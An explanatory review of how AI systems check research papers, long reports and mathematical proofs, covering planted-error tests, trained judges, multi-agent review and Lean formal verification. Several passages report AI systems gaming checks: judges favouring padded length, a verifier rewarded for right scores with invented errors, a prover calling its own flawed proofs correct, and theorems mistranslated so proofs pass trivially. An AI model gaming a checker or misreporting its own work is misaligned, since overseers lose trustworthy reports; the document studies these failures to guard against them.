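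Running the same model three times caught no additional errors, but combining different models did. Together, the general-purpose models caught 91 of the 100 errors, and adding the two commercial tools raised this to 93. This fits the evidence from multi-agent debate that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. But combining reviewers also accumulates their false alarms. The 11 reviewers in Litvak's full table made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, many of them presumably duplicates.

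All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the statements that the authors had registered their plans in advance and reported all their measures. Without those statements, a careful referee would ask whether the authors had tried many analyses and reported only the one that worked. Similarly, if the arithmetic paper left out how long each model trained, a reviewer would have to notice that the comparison depends on the missing training times.

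How easily a reviewer can find a planted fault depends largely on whether it contradicts another part of the paper. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), one edit changes a paper to state that a model was trained and tested on the same data, while another section still describes separate sets. A reviewer can find this error by comparing the two passages. That would not be enough for the arithmetic paper with unequal training, which contains no such contradiction.

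The weakest results come from models fine-tuned to write reviews. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 177 errors in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine-learning papers. On the astrophysics papers, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer found 40.7% of the errors, the best single model about 62%, and a system called Skepthical about 71%. Two openly available models fine-tuned for machine-learning reviews found at most 2.8%, even on the machine-learning papers. CycleReviewer and DeepReview did similarly badly in tests by Fang and colleagues. Fine-tuning on human reviews may mainly teach a model what reviews look like, but the fine-tuned models are also small, so size could explain part of the gap.

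The best current models identify more than half of planted errors when these include statistical mistakes and contradictions. The systems that Fang and colleagues tested identify at most about a quarter of faults in the links between results, conclusions and findings. The two rates come from different models as well as different faults, so they don't show that links are harder to check. Neither Litvak nor Fang and colleagues compared reviews of damaged papers with reviews of harmlessly edited ones, so their results also don't show whether a stronger reviewer would lower its overall rating for a broken argument.

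### The logic of long research reports

A reviewer of scientific papers can at least expect methods, results and conclusions in familiar places. Research agents also write long reports on open questions, such as the state of a market, by searching the web and combining what they find. These reports can cite accurate facts and still fail to support their conclusions. Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026), in *ReportLogic*, define the logical quality of such a report as how well a reader can trace, understand and verify its reasoning. They divide it into three levels with eight dimensions:

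- Macro-logic concerns the whole report: whether it answers the question with a clear central claim, whether each section contributes to it, and whether the report is consistent.
- Expositional logic concerns the flow: whether the report introduces concepts before it uses them, and whether each passage builds on the one before.
- Structural logic concerns support: whether the evidence is sufficient and relevant, whether the report explains why the evidence supports the claim, and whether it states limits and counterarguments.

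The philosopher Stephen Toulmin used the term "warrant" for the explanation of why evidence supports a claim. In the arithmetic paper, the warrant for Conclusion 2 is that the two models differed only in the order of their exercises. Unequal training makes this warrant false. A market report in the study lacked a warrant. It stated that growth in the biomedical industry had raised demand for machines that break open cells, but never explained which laboratory work was growing or why it needed more of these machines.

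Another report divided Chinese households into nine groups. Each share it gave looked plausible by itself, but the shares for groups two to nine add up to about 106%, even before counting the richest group.

Zhao and colleagues collected questions from existing benchmarks for research agents and from the question sites Zhihu and Quora. Four models wrote reports from web search results. For each pair of reports on the same question, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote a guide that turned the eight dimensions into specific points to compare, with passages to look at and examples of good and bad reasoning. Three trained annotators then chose the better report by majority vote, which produced 1,572 labelled pairs.

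The guides made the annotators more consistent. Any two annotators agreed on 70.1% of pairs without guidance, 78.7% with fixed definitions of the dimensions, and 81.7% with the tailored guides. Some of this improvement may have come from the guides pointing every annotator to the same passages and suggesting how to judge them. Agreement was lowest on internal consistency, with a kappa of 0.42, compared with 0.73 for warrants and 0.78 for evidence. This is possibly because contradictions, though fairly objective faults, are hard to spot when the conflicting statements are pages apart.

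### A judge trained on logic

Having people compare long reports is slow and expensive, so Zhao and colleagues trained a model, LogicJudge, to do it. They had o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro compare tens of thousands of pairs of reports, and kept a pair only if all three models agreed and their verdict stayed the same when the order of the reports was swapped. They built LogicJudge on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and trained it first to imitate these verdicts and the reasons given for them, then by reinforcement learning with a reward for choosing the right report.

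The test counted a judge as correct only if it chose the same report as the annotators in both orders.

| Judge | Research-agent benchmarks | Zhihu | Quora |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogicJudge | 74.5% | 75.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 73.5% | 71.7% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking mode | 65.7% | 41.9% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5 | 62.8% | 71.6% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.6% | 70.8% | 34.0% |
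| Majority vote of o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7% | 73.6% | 71.3% |

LogicJudge had the highest agreement on all three sets, but its lead over the best alternative was only one to two points. On the first set, with 102 pairs, it beat Qwen3-Max by one pair. Its main advantage was consistency, since several other judges did well on one set and badly on another. Longer reasoning before judging didn't reliably help.

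These percentages measure how often a judge chose the better report overall, which depends on organisation and flow as well as support. A judge could reach 75% mostly by recognising the better-organised report. To test for faults in support alone, Zhao and colleagues had to damage the reports deliberately, as Dycke and Gurevych had done with papers.

### Broken support and extra length

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote altered versions of 300 reports, and two annotators screened them. In one test, the altered version was worse than the original on exactly one dimension, for instance because it lacked a warrant found in the original. In the other, the claims, evidence and reasoning stayed the same, but the wording or presentation changed. Some versions repeated the same points in other words, and others added headings, more cautious phrasing, the label "evidence" on existing statements, or words such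 as "because" and "therefore". Each judge compared the altered version with the original.

DeepSeek-V3 missed defects in nearly every dimension, while GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-Max missed considerably fewer. The reasoning model o3 had particular trouble detecting missing warrants and passages that did not follow from one another. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it fills such gaps itself and judges the repaired argument instead of the written one. That is plausible, but the experiment recorded only the verdicts, so it doesn't show what the model inferred. When o3 did penalise a defect, it usually marked down only the right dimension.

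Of the superficial changes, added length swayed the judges most consistently. Headings and evidence labels also had an effect, and cautious phrasing had the least. Most of the changes had little effect on LogicJudge, but length swayed it too, probably because repetition makes claims look easier to trace to their support when two reports are otherwise equal.

A judge that prefers a version with headings or explicit connectives isn't clearly making a mistake under the definition in *ReportLogic*, because a reader may find that version easier to follow. A preference for padding is harder to defend, since padding adds nothing to verify and gives the reader more to search through. In a loop that revises a report and keeps whichever draft the judge prefers, that preference would favour longer drafts even when the support for their conclusions had not improved.

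## Multi-agent feedback on finished research papers

Tests with planted errors measure whether a reviewer notices them. But people who ask a model for comments usually want help with a paper they believe is sound. They can give it to one model for a single pass or, at a much higher cost, to a team of agents that discuss it first. Developers of such teams report better feedback, but researchers who compared the two on their own economics papers, 44 in all, preferred the single pass.

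### Splitting a paper among agents

Early multi-agent systems divided papers among agents because many papers were too long for one model to read. *MARG* (D'Arcy, Hope and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of GPT-4 that can take in about 8,000 tokens, so it cuts each paper into chunks at paragraph breaks and gives each chunk to a worker agent. A leader agent sends requests to all the workers at once and collects their replies. An expert agent, which has a special prompt but no extra knowledge, helps the leader with one part of the task. Three such groups write comments on experiments, clarity and impact, and further groups refine or drop each comment.

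The expert on experiments comes close to checking a support link. It designs experiments to test the paper's main claims, and the group compares these with the experiments in the paper. Without this expert, the model could criticise a bad experiment but struggled to notice that one was missing. An agent that designed the comparison in the arithmetic paper would probably give both models the same amount of training, and so have a reason to look up the number of steps.

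However, one worker might receive the chunk with the 20,000 steps and another the chunk with the results, so the leader could detect the fault only if it received both facts. D'Arcy and colleagues found that agents sometimes left key information out of their messages. The scaffold also had to break up loops in which the agents kept thanking one another.

In a user study, this system produced 3.7 comments per paper that users rated as good, compared with 1.7 from a single agent. The share of generic comments fell from 60% to 29%. But the single agent also received the paper in chunks, so the study didn't compare the system with a model that could read the whole paper at once.

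The system could write good comments and still miss serious errors. While tuning the prompts, D'Arcy and colleagues deleted whole sections from some papers and added absurd claims to others, such as that the method "achieves artificial general intelligence". They were surprised that the system often had trouble recognising these errors, and they used the altered papers to find its blind spots.

Current models can read a whole paper, so newer teams of agents tend to divide the work by viewpoint. In *Can LLMs Perform Technical Comprehension of Computer Architecture Papers?* (2026), for example, each reviewer agent reads the full text as a different kind of expert. The case for a team now depends on whether several viewpoints, or a debate between them, produce better criticism than one careful reading.

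### What the authors of 44 papers preferred

In *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, Havranek and Irsova (2026) compared multi-agent and single-pass feedback on economics meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of earlier studies. They built two multi-agent debate tools, mad-research and paper-workshop, and expected both to beat a single pass by a frontier model. They registered their plan before the experiment. Researchers ranked three reports on their own meta-analysis, one from each method, by how useful each would be for improving the paper. The reports did not reveal which method had produced them.

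All three reports had to use the same template and be the same length. This prevented a tool from winning just by writing more, since added length swayed most of the judges that Zhao and colleagues tested. The length limit may also have put the debate tools at a disadvantage, because a tool that found more problems had no more room to describe them.

The authors ranked the single pass 0.66 places higher than mad-research on average (95% interval 0.32 to 1.00) and 0.57 places higher than paper-workshop (0.16 to 0.95). Three ranks add up to six, so if every ranking was complete, the average ranks were about 1.59 for the single pass, 2.16 for paper-workshop and 2.25 for mad-research. Random ranking would give each an average of 2. If there was one ranking per paper, the single pass came first in between 18 and 31 of the 44 rankings, so a substantial minority of authors, and possibly a majority,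 preferred one of the debate reports.

Paper-workshop used about thirty times as many tokens as the single pass, so a lack of computation can't explain why it lost. Handing work from agent to agent may have contributed to the loss. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes experiments on reasoning problems in which a single agent with the same budget nearly always matched or beat a team. The researchers attribute this to the information that can be lost at every handoff. Teams did better when the input text was badly corrupted, but a finished paper is usually clean text.

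Havranek and Irsova measured how useful the reports seemed to authors in one field. Nobody planted faults in the papers, so the rankings don't show which method would find more faults. An author may well prefer a comment that is easy to act on to a correct objection that would invalidate the main conclusion. The experiment also ended with the ranking, before any author had repaired an argument. But authors know their papers well and can quickly recognise an objection based on a misreading, so they probably ranked reports lower for some false alarms.

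Some authors also remembered the journal's referee report. They usually ranked it above all three AI reports and never ranked it last. But they knew which report was the referee's, and it had arrived while the paper could still change. The AI reports covered the finished paper, after referees had already had a chance to point out its most obvious problems.

### The same reports before model judges

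In a separate exercise, Havranek and Irsova had three AI judges rank the reports. The judges almost always placed the real referee report last. They also disagreed with the authors about the AI reports. The Gemini judge ranked paper-workshop first, while the authors had ranked the single pass first.

No Gemini model had written any of the reports, so this reversal can't have come from the judge preferring text from its own model family. The judge must have responded to something else, possibly a more professional tone or a sound criticism that the authors undervalued. The rankings don't show what it was.

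Either way, a developer who relied on this judge would adopt paper-workshop and pay for thirty times the tokens to deliver reports that the authors found less useful. Tuning the prompts to raise this judge's scores could then widen the gap between those scores and what authors find useful.

Other human readers have agreed with the model judges. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports on a Harvard working paper in which both an AI judge and former journal editors preferred AI-written reviews of unpublished papers to those of well-paid experts in a large majority of comparisons. Unlike the economists, these editors did not know which reviews came from people, and they were judging feedback on somebody else's work. The economists' disagreement with the model judges may therefore partly reflect their memory of the human reviews and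 their position as authors, as well as a difference between people and models.

Model judges also match human rankings imperfectly when they read research proposals. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compares rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The best model, GPT-4.1, had a tau of 0.42 with the average ranking of a human panel, while individual human reviewers had 0.57. If there are no ties, the model put about 71% of pairs in the same order as the panel, and individual reviewers about 79%. The gap is modest, and the human reviewers often disagreed with each other too.

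Hearing a debate before deciding might improve a model judge's accuracy. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires tested debate with 100 scientific and technical questions, each with one true and one false answer. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the opposing answers for three rounds. According to El Cronista's *Investigación de la UBA*, human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Guessing would give 50%, so merely making the judges less confident would have produced some of this gain, but not the part above 50%.

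*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) finds that debate did not generally improve model judges' performance. Debate tended to help judges whose initial view was right and hurt those whose view was wrong, and these effects cancelled out on average. If a judge already prefers the less useful report, a debate may only strengthen that preference.

### An author agent that answers each objection

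The debate tools did worse on usefulness, but debate might still help remove bad objections. *DIAGPaper* (Zou, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) presents a system built for this task. One agent reads the paper under review and decides which criteria matter for it, such as the quality of a new dataset. A separate reviewer agent then looks for weaknesses under each criterion and records where each one occurs in the paper.

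An author agent with access to the full paper contests each weakness separately. It judges whether the criticism is fully valid, partly valid or invalid, and how strongly the paper's text supports it. The reviewer can reply, for up to three rounds, and the system drops weaknesses whose combined score stays too low. This removes about 40% to 60% of the original weaknesses.

The value of such a filter depends on which objections it removes. The critic from the first section makes 35 objections, of which eight are right. If the author agent removes 18 false alarms, eight of the remaining 17 objections are right, and the share rises from 23% to 47%. If it removes 18 objections at random, the share stays at about 23%, and about half of the real faults disappear from the review. The removal rate is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether the filter improves the review. A filter also can't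 identify faults that every reviewer missed.

Zou and colleagues define a valid weakness as one supported by specific evidence in the paper. They don't verify whether the paper's scientific claims are true. The objection about unequal training should count as valid, since the methods section gives both step counts. The comment that the paper tests only one size of model might also count, and it is equally true of the undamaged version.

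The system then ranks the surviving objections by severity:

$$s = 0.5\,I + 0.3\,v + 0.2\,e,$$

where $v$ scores validity and $e$ scores the evidence. $I$ is the frequency of that category of weakness in meta-reviews, the summaries that senior reviewers write before a decision, divided by its frequency in individual reviews. Zou and colleagues calculated it from more than 15,000 conference papers. The ranking therefore reflects what usually decides a paper's acceptance. It has no term for how many of this paper's conclusions depend on the faulty step, so a fatal flaw in a category that meta-reviews seldom mention could rank below a routine complaint.

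Zou and colleagues compared DIAGPaper's objections with human reviews from two benchmarks. One has 993 papers with 3,759 reviews. The other has 100 papers, for which senior reviewers had marked 1,374 passages of criticism as valid and 364 as invalid. They report that DIAGPaper's comments matched the human criticisms better, and were more specific to each paper, than those from either single models, such as GPT-4o, or other multi-agent systems, including MARG.

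This is evidence that the system writes criticism like that of human reviewers, and the second benchmark excludes some human mistakes. But a correct objection that no human reviewer raised counts against the system. Another weakness is that a system can improve its score for invalid criticism without repeating less of it. The score is the system's overlap with the invalid passages divided by the product of its precision and recall on the valid ones, and lower is better. If two systems both have an overlap of 0.20, one with precision and recall of 0.4 scores 1.25 and one with precision and recall of 0.5 scores 0.80.

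### Reviews that guide a revision

*Discuss More, Comment Less* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) directly measured whether a review loop improves the next draft. Its system, RoundtableReview, runs six reviewers on the same model, GLM-5.2. Three have academic roles and three have industry roles, and each searches a different source, such as recent papers, patents or code repositories. Each reviewer first writes up to three comments alone. The other five then mark each comment as acceptable, in need of improvement or wrong, and a comment is dropped if at least three reject it. Reviewers can then keep, revise or withdraw their surviving comments.

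The reviewers then take a weighted vote. Each can support at most three comments and counts as opposing the rest, so a correct comment can lose because others seemed more important. On academic papers, the "technical expert", who checks soundness and feasibility, also has less weight (0.99) than the "strategic leader" (1.35). Finally, a chair merges the approved comments into three to six recommendations.

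Reviewers may not list a limitation as a weakness if the paper already acknowledges it in its sections on limitations or future work. This rule discourages lazy comments, but it could also keep reviewers from objecting to a broken argument. If the arithmetic paper's limitations section mentioned the unequal training but Conclusion 2 and the abstract stayed the same, reviewers could not list the unequal training as a weakness, even though it is the only objection that matters.

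Zhou and colleagues compared RoundtableReview with GLM-5.2 reviewing alone and with the reviewer from AI Scientist-v2. Two automatic writing systems, ARIS and PaperOrchestra, each wrote 40 papers from supplied ideas and experiment logs, then revised them using a review. Three model judges compared each original draft with its revision. The table shows how often the revision won on overall quality in four combinations of writing system and judge.

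| Writing system and judge | GLM-5.2 alone | AI Scientist-v2 | RoundtableReview |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIS, Claude Fable 5 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 92.5% |
| ARIS, GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 50.0% | 97.5% |
| ARIS, Qwen3.8-Max | 80.0% | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| PaperOrchestra, Claude Fable 5 | 60.0% | 45.0% | 87.5% |

This is the best evidence here for using a team, especially since RoundtableReview gave fewer comments than its rivals. Zhou and colleagues report that it also did better than them in a blind human evaluation. They also tested versions without the discussion and without the weighted vote, and report that both made the system more effective.

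But the experiment provides little evidence about whether the arguments became sounder. The writing systems worked from fixed experiment logs, so a revision could describe the evidence more fully or more cautiously but presumably couldn't add new experiments. Yet the judges saw large gains in "scientific depth". With ARIS, GPT-5.6 Sol preferred the draft revised after a RoundtableReview review on this measure for all 40 papers.

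Claude Fable 5 also directly compared ARIS papers revised after RoundtableReview with the same papers revised after a review by GLM-5.2 alone. Each method won 17 comparisons on overall quality, and six were ties. RoundtableReview led 23 to three on clarity of writing and 19 to three on logical flow. The single reviewer led 19 to ten on scientific depth, 20 to 11 on technical execution and 20 to ten on presentation of evidence. In this comparison, which used one judge and one writing system, the team's reviews led to better-written papers, while the single reviewer's led to better technical content.

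## Proofs checked by models and by formal proof checkers

Authors, editors and model judges disagreed about which reviews of a research paper were best. Mathematics leaves less room for such disagreement because each step of a proof either follows from what came before or doesn't, and in most proofs one false step leaves the theorem unproved. A model can check a proof like any other text, by reading it and writing objections. If somebody has translated the proof into a formal language, a program can also check every step exactly.

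### A prover and a verifier

Le Duc and Liberti (2025), in *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, set out the basic loop. They give two copies of GPT-5 different instructions:

1. The prover receives a theorem and writes a proof in ordinary mathematical language.
2. The verifier accepts or rejects the proof. If it rejects the proof, it has to state where the problem arises and give evidence for it.
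3. The prover writes a new proof, with the old one and the verifier's objection in its input.
4. The loop ends when the verifier accepts a proof or the number of rounds reaches a limit.
5. The prover translates the accepted proof into Lean, a programming language whose checker tests proofs step by step.
6. A person compares the premises and conclusion of the Lean version with the original theorem. If they match, Lean checks the proof.

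The verifier has to identify a specific faulty step. But the same model writes and verifies the proof, so it may well miss its own mistakes. The last two steps of the procedure guard against proofs whose mistakes it misses.

Le Duc and Liberti announced solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and to almost a third of 66 open conjectures in number theory, but they warn at the start of their paper that none of its proofs should count as correct yet. Translating the proofs into Lean, partly by hand, was taking much longer than expected, so most of the announced results were proofs that the model verifier had accepted.

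Some systems have no exact check at the end. *ReasFlow* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes whole papers in applied mathematics and audits its own derivations before a person reads them. The system scored highest among several research agents, but a model reviewer gave those scores, so they don't establish that the proofs are right.

### One agent with the right to edit

Hard problems may take many rounds, and later rounds build on whatever earlier ones produced. In *Bolzano*, Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (2026) present a system that keeps this material in three shared documents. One contains ideas, conjectures and failed approaches, another contains detailed candidate proofs, and the third explains the current outcome to the researcher. In each round, one or more provers read the documents and work on the problem without seeing one another's new responses. The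 verifier then reads all the responses, looks for unjustified steps and decides what to keep, and only its edits reach the documents.

This rule keeps a prover's mistake out of the record unless the verifier accepts it. But if the verifier accepts a false lemma (a minor result that helps to prove a larger one), every later prover will treat it as established, and a proof that relies on it may be otherwise flawless. Zámečník and colleagues warn that later agents may repeat such a lemma with increasing confidence. The verifier can replace earlier material, but it must first detect the error it missed.

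In an initial study, experts checked Bolzano's proofs for eight problems they had selected. Zámečník and colleagues then ran Bolzano, without human guidance on any particular problem, on about 3,800 open problems that models had extracted from research papers.

| Source of the problems | Model | Problems | Promising | Counted as solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New preprints in combinatorics and algorithms | GPT-5.5 | 1,600 | 250 | 90 |
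| STOC 2026, a theoretical computer science conference | GPT-5.5 | 420 | 41 | 4 |
| Earlier conferences in the same field | GPT-5.6 Sol | 900 | 57 | 40 |
| A combinatorics workshop | GPT-5.6 Sol | 880 | 137 | 80 |

The last column adds up to 214, but 210 are estimates that rest partly on a model's assessment of the proofs. The other four are the STOC results, which the team checked carefully and the source papers' authors confirmed, though for two of them the authors reviewed only the main idea. The team counted a tenth of the promising results as solved in the STOC row and between 36% and 70% in the other rows. Much of this difference probably comes from the stricter standard for STOC, where the team counted only results it had sent to the authors. More of the STOC results may be correct.

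All these runs used a single prover, so they don't show whether parallel provers help. The team also didn't compare Bolzano with the same models working without it. Some of Bolzano's failures were invalid arguments, missing assumptions or rediscoveries of known results. Others were proofs of a weaker version of the question, which may leave the original problem open even if every step is correct.

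### Training a model to verify

The verifiers in these two systems are general models with special instructions. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained one for the task. They collected 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample of these. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof scored 0. The verifier had to read a proof, summarise any problems and give a score. If the experts' score was $s$ and the verifier's was $s'$, it received

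$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|,$$

provided that its answer had the required format.

Only the score affects this reward. Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that may be zero, and the experts score it 0. A verifier that also scores it 0, but complains about an imaginary error in another paragraph, gets the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the criticisms themselves, and trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the problems that a verifier lists exist and justify its score. The reward became

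$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}},$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 for an answer in the right format and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's rating. Since the terms multiply, an imaginary error with a rating of 0 now earns nothing, even with the right score.

The meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. So the first version had given some correct scores for bad reasons, which a test of its scores alone would have missed. The real gain may be somewhat smaller, because the meta-verifier that rated the criticisms also supplied the reward used in training.

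The team also used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs. When they asked this model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. This is the same difficulty that models had with self-revision when they got no outside feedback. Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded honest self-assessment:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot (0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z).$$

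$R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof. $R_Z$ rewards a self-assessment that agrees with this score and lists genuine problems. If the verifier scores a proof 0 but the model calls it perfect, the total reward is 0. If the model instead describes the flaw accurately, the reward is 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment receives the full reward of 1.

As the proofs improved, experts needed longer to label them. In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with repeated model checks. A proof got a low score only if several analyses gave that score and the meta-verifier confirmed their objections, and it got a 1 if no analysis produced a confirmed objection. The team reports that these labels agreed well with expert judgements but gives no rate of agreement.

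For the hardest problems, the final model starts with 64 proofs and writes 64 analyses of each. It then pairs each of the 64 best proofs with eight of its analyses, preferably ones that report problems, and writes a new proof from every pair. It repeats this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passes all 64 checks.

Experts marked the model's best proofs from three contests. It fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, where it also earned partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, it solved 11 of the 12 problems and made minor errors in the last. It scored 118 points out of 120, while the best human score was 90. According to Shao and colleagues, the proofs for the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and for the other problems the model typically identified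 the real faults in its proofs.

This is good evidence that training can make a model a useful judge of contest proofs. The evidence that the model writes better proofs than other models is weaker. It beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems, but its own verifier graded the proofs, and the model had been trained to get high scores from that verifier.

### Checking research proofs one step at a time

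Research proofs are harder to check, partly because they rely on results and conventions from outside the text. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tested an agent on 21 AI-written proofs for First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems. OpenAI writes in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness on these problems is hard to establish without expert review. Even OpenAI was confident about one of its own attempts that it later judged incorrect, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

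Sun's agent splits a proof into small steps and tries to write out each one in detail. For each step, it lists the facts taken from the proof, the outside results and the trivial rules used. The agent marks a step as verified only if the detailed version has no gaps and every outside result has either a proof or a precise source. It marks a step as flawed only if it finds a specific fault, such as a false statement or a misapplied theorem, and confirms that fault on a second look. It leaves all other steps open.

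The agent accepts a proof only when it has verified every step. It rejects the proof if it confirms a flaw, or if five attempts in a row make no progress.

Sun compared the agent with three simpler methods, using models from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 generation. A method got credit for rejecting an invalid proof only if it also identified a faulty step. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted, of 11 | Invalid proofs rejected, of 10 | Correct, of 21 |
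|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof, told to be strict | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Sun's agent | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The agent rejected all 10 invalid proofs and accepted 8 of the 11 valid ones. Ten proofs are too few to show that it rarely accepts an invalid one, since a verifier that accepts a quarter of invalid proofs would still reject all 10 about 6% of the time. The share of valid proofs it accepts is also uncertain, and could be from 39% to 94% given this result. The agent gave the same verdicts in all three runs, but the runs used the same 21 proofs, so they don't enlarge the sample.

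Reading one sentence at a time also got 18 right. It caught one fewer invalid proof than the agent and accepted one more valid one, so the experiment gives little evidence that the agent's elaborate record-keeping helped. Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 21 right when Sun simply asked it to find any flaws or important gaps. Sun suspects that Gemini's training included discussions of these public problems. Sun discarded and repeated any agent run with First Proof in its log, but the models behind the agent may also have seen such material in training.

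The three valid proofs that the agent rejected all relied on unstated conventions. One was about a subgroup of a certain kind of Lie group, a mathematical object that describes continuous symmetries. Specialists assume that such a subgroup is linear, meaning that matrices can represent it, but the general definition doesn't guarantee this. The agent rejected the proof because it didn't state this assumption. Sun counts the rejection as an error because experts had judged the proof valid. The objection could still help the author, who can answer it by adding one sentence.

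### Why long proofs are hard to pass

Strict checking of every step becomes costly as proofs get longer. Suppose a verifier wrongly objects to a correct step with probability $q$, independently each time. A valid proof with $n$ steps then gets at least one false alarm with probability

$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

If $q$ is 1%, the verifier rejects 33% of valid 40-step proofs and 63% of valid 100-step proofs. To reject no more than 5% of valid 40-step proofs, it could raise false alarms on at most 0.13% of steps. Research proofs can easily have more than 40 steps at the level of detail that Sun's agent requires.

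Checking every objection a second time helps, as long as the second check is independent of the first. If each check has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a valid step, and an objection has to survive both, the verifier rejects only 0.4% of valid 40-step proofs. But it also misses more real faults. If each check recognises a real fault 90% of the time, the two together catch 81%. The checks also may not be independent. A model that wrongly objects to a step because of an unfamiliar convention will probably make the same mistake in the second check, which may be why the three valid proofs were still rejected after Sun's confirmation step.

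Repeated checks of a whole proof can still let a flawed proof through. Suppose one analysis has a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw. If the analyses were independent, all 64 of DeepSeekMath-V2's checks would miss it only 0.1% of the time. But each round of the search writes 512 new proofs, and if every one had a flaw this hard to find, there would be a 45% chance that at least one passed every check. All 64 analyses also come from the same model, so a flaw that the model can't recognise at all would pass every check. Expert marking of the contest proofs matters because the model's own checks can miss flaws in these ways.

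### What Lean guarantees

Lean avoids these problems because it checks proofs by fixed rules instead of estimating whether each step is plausible. The author writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel accepts a complete proof of any length, the theorem follows from Lean's axioms, unless the kernel has a bug. A rejection is less informative, because the idea may be sound and its translation into Lean incomplete.

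An author can leave a gap in a Lean file by using the keyword "sorry" in place of a proof, and everything that builds on it inherits the gap, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains. An author can also add new axioms, or hand part of the checking to the compiler, so that readers have to trust more code. All three shortcuts are easy to find by searching the files. The noze article examines the Lean proofs for OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an earlier set of results, and finds none of these shortcuts in the ten main files.

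No search can find a theorem that says the wrong thing. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody is known to have proved, claims that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a model translates it into Lean but forgets to require that the second number is prime:

- Intended statement: for every even $n > 2$, there are primes $p$ and $q$ with $n = p + q$.
- Formal statement: for every even $n > 2$, there are a prime $p$ and a whole number $q$ with $n = p + q$.

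The formal statement can be proved in one line by taking $p = 2$ and $q = n - 2$. Lean would correctly accept this proof, but it doesn't prove Goldbach's conjecture. A reader would spot the omission here in seconds. In research, a statement may depend on dozens of new definitions in other files, and a small error in any of them can change the theorem's meaning.

Le Duc and Liberti therefore have a person compare the premises and conclusions. Even then, they prove only that the Lean proof is valid. The written proof may still contain an error, because nobody has compared the steps in between.

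In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and that formalisation and verification took another 17. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but Lean hasn't checked the argument in the paper.

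### Checking the links before the claims

*Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates research proofs into Lean and checks the meaning of the theorem separately from its proof. A formalisation agent first translates the theorem. Lean checks that the translation is well-formed, and the agent then compares it with the original text, including the full definition of every new concept. Once the translation passes both checks, the system locks it so that later agents can't make the proof easier by changing the theorem.

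Proof agents then divide the theorem into smaller claims. Before they work on any of these, they must prove in Lean that the smaller claims, taken as assumptions, imply the theorem. The system accepts the division only after this proof, and it applies the same rule to every further division. Each support link in the resulting argument graph is therefore a proved implication. In the arithmetic paper, this would mean proving that Conclusions 1 and 2 together imply the finding before checking whether either conclusion is true.

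*Gödel's Poetry* (Davis, 2025) uses a similar procedure, and one of its examples shows that a valid division need not be useful. To prove that there are infinitely many primes, a model proposed five smaller claims, the fifth of which was the theorem itself. The theorem follows trivially from that claim, so the check on the division would pass even if the other four were useless. The proof agents would then still have to prove the original theorem.

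A valid link can also connect the wrong claims. Turing Agent's proof agents may request a review of meaning when a concept or assumption is unclear, but not for every claim, because each review takes extra model calls. At the end, an independent copy of Lean's kernel checks the whole proof, and a review agent compares the proof with the written argument. The review agent looks for missing steps, unsupported assumptions and substitute arguments, so it might well have flagged a mismatch like the one in the Navier–Stokes proof.

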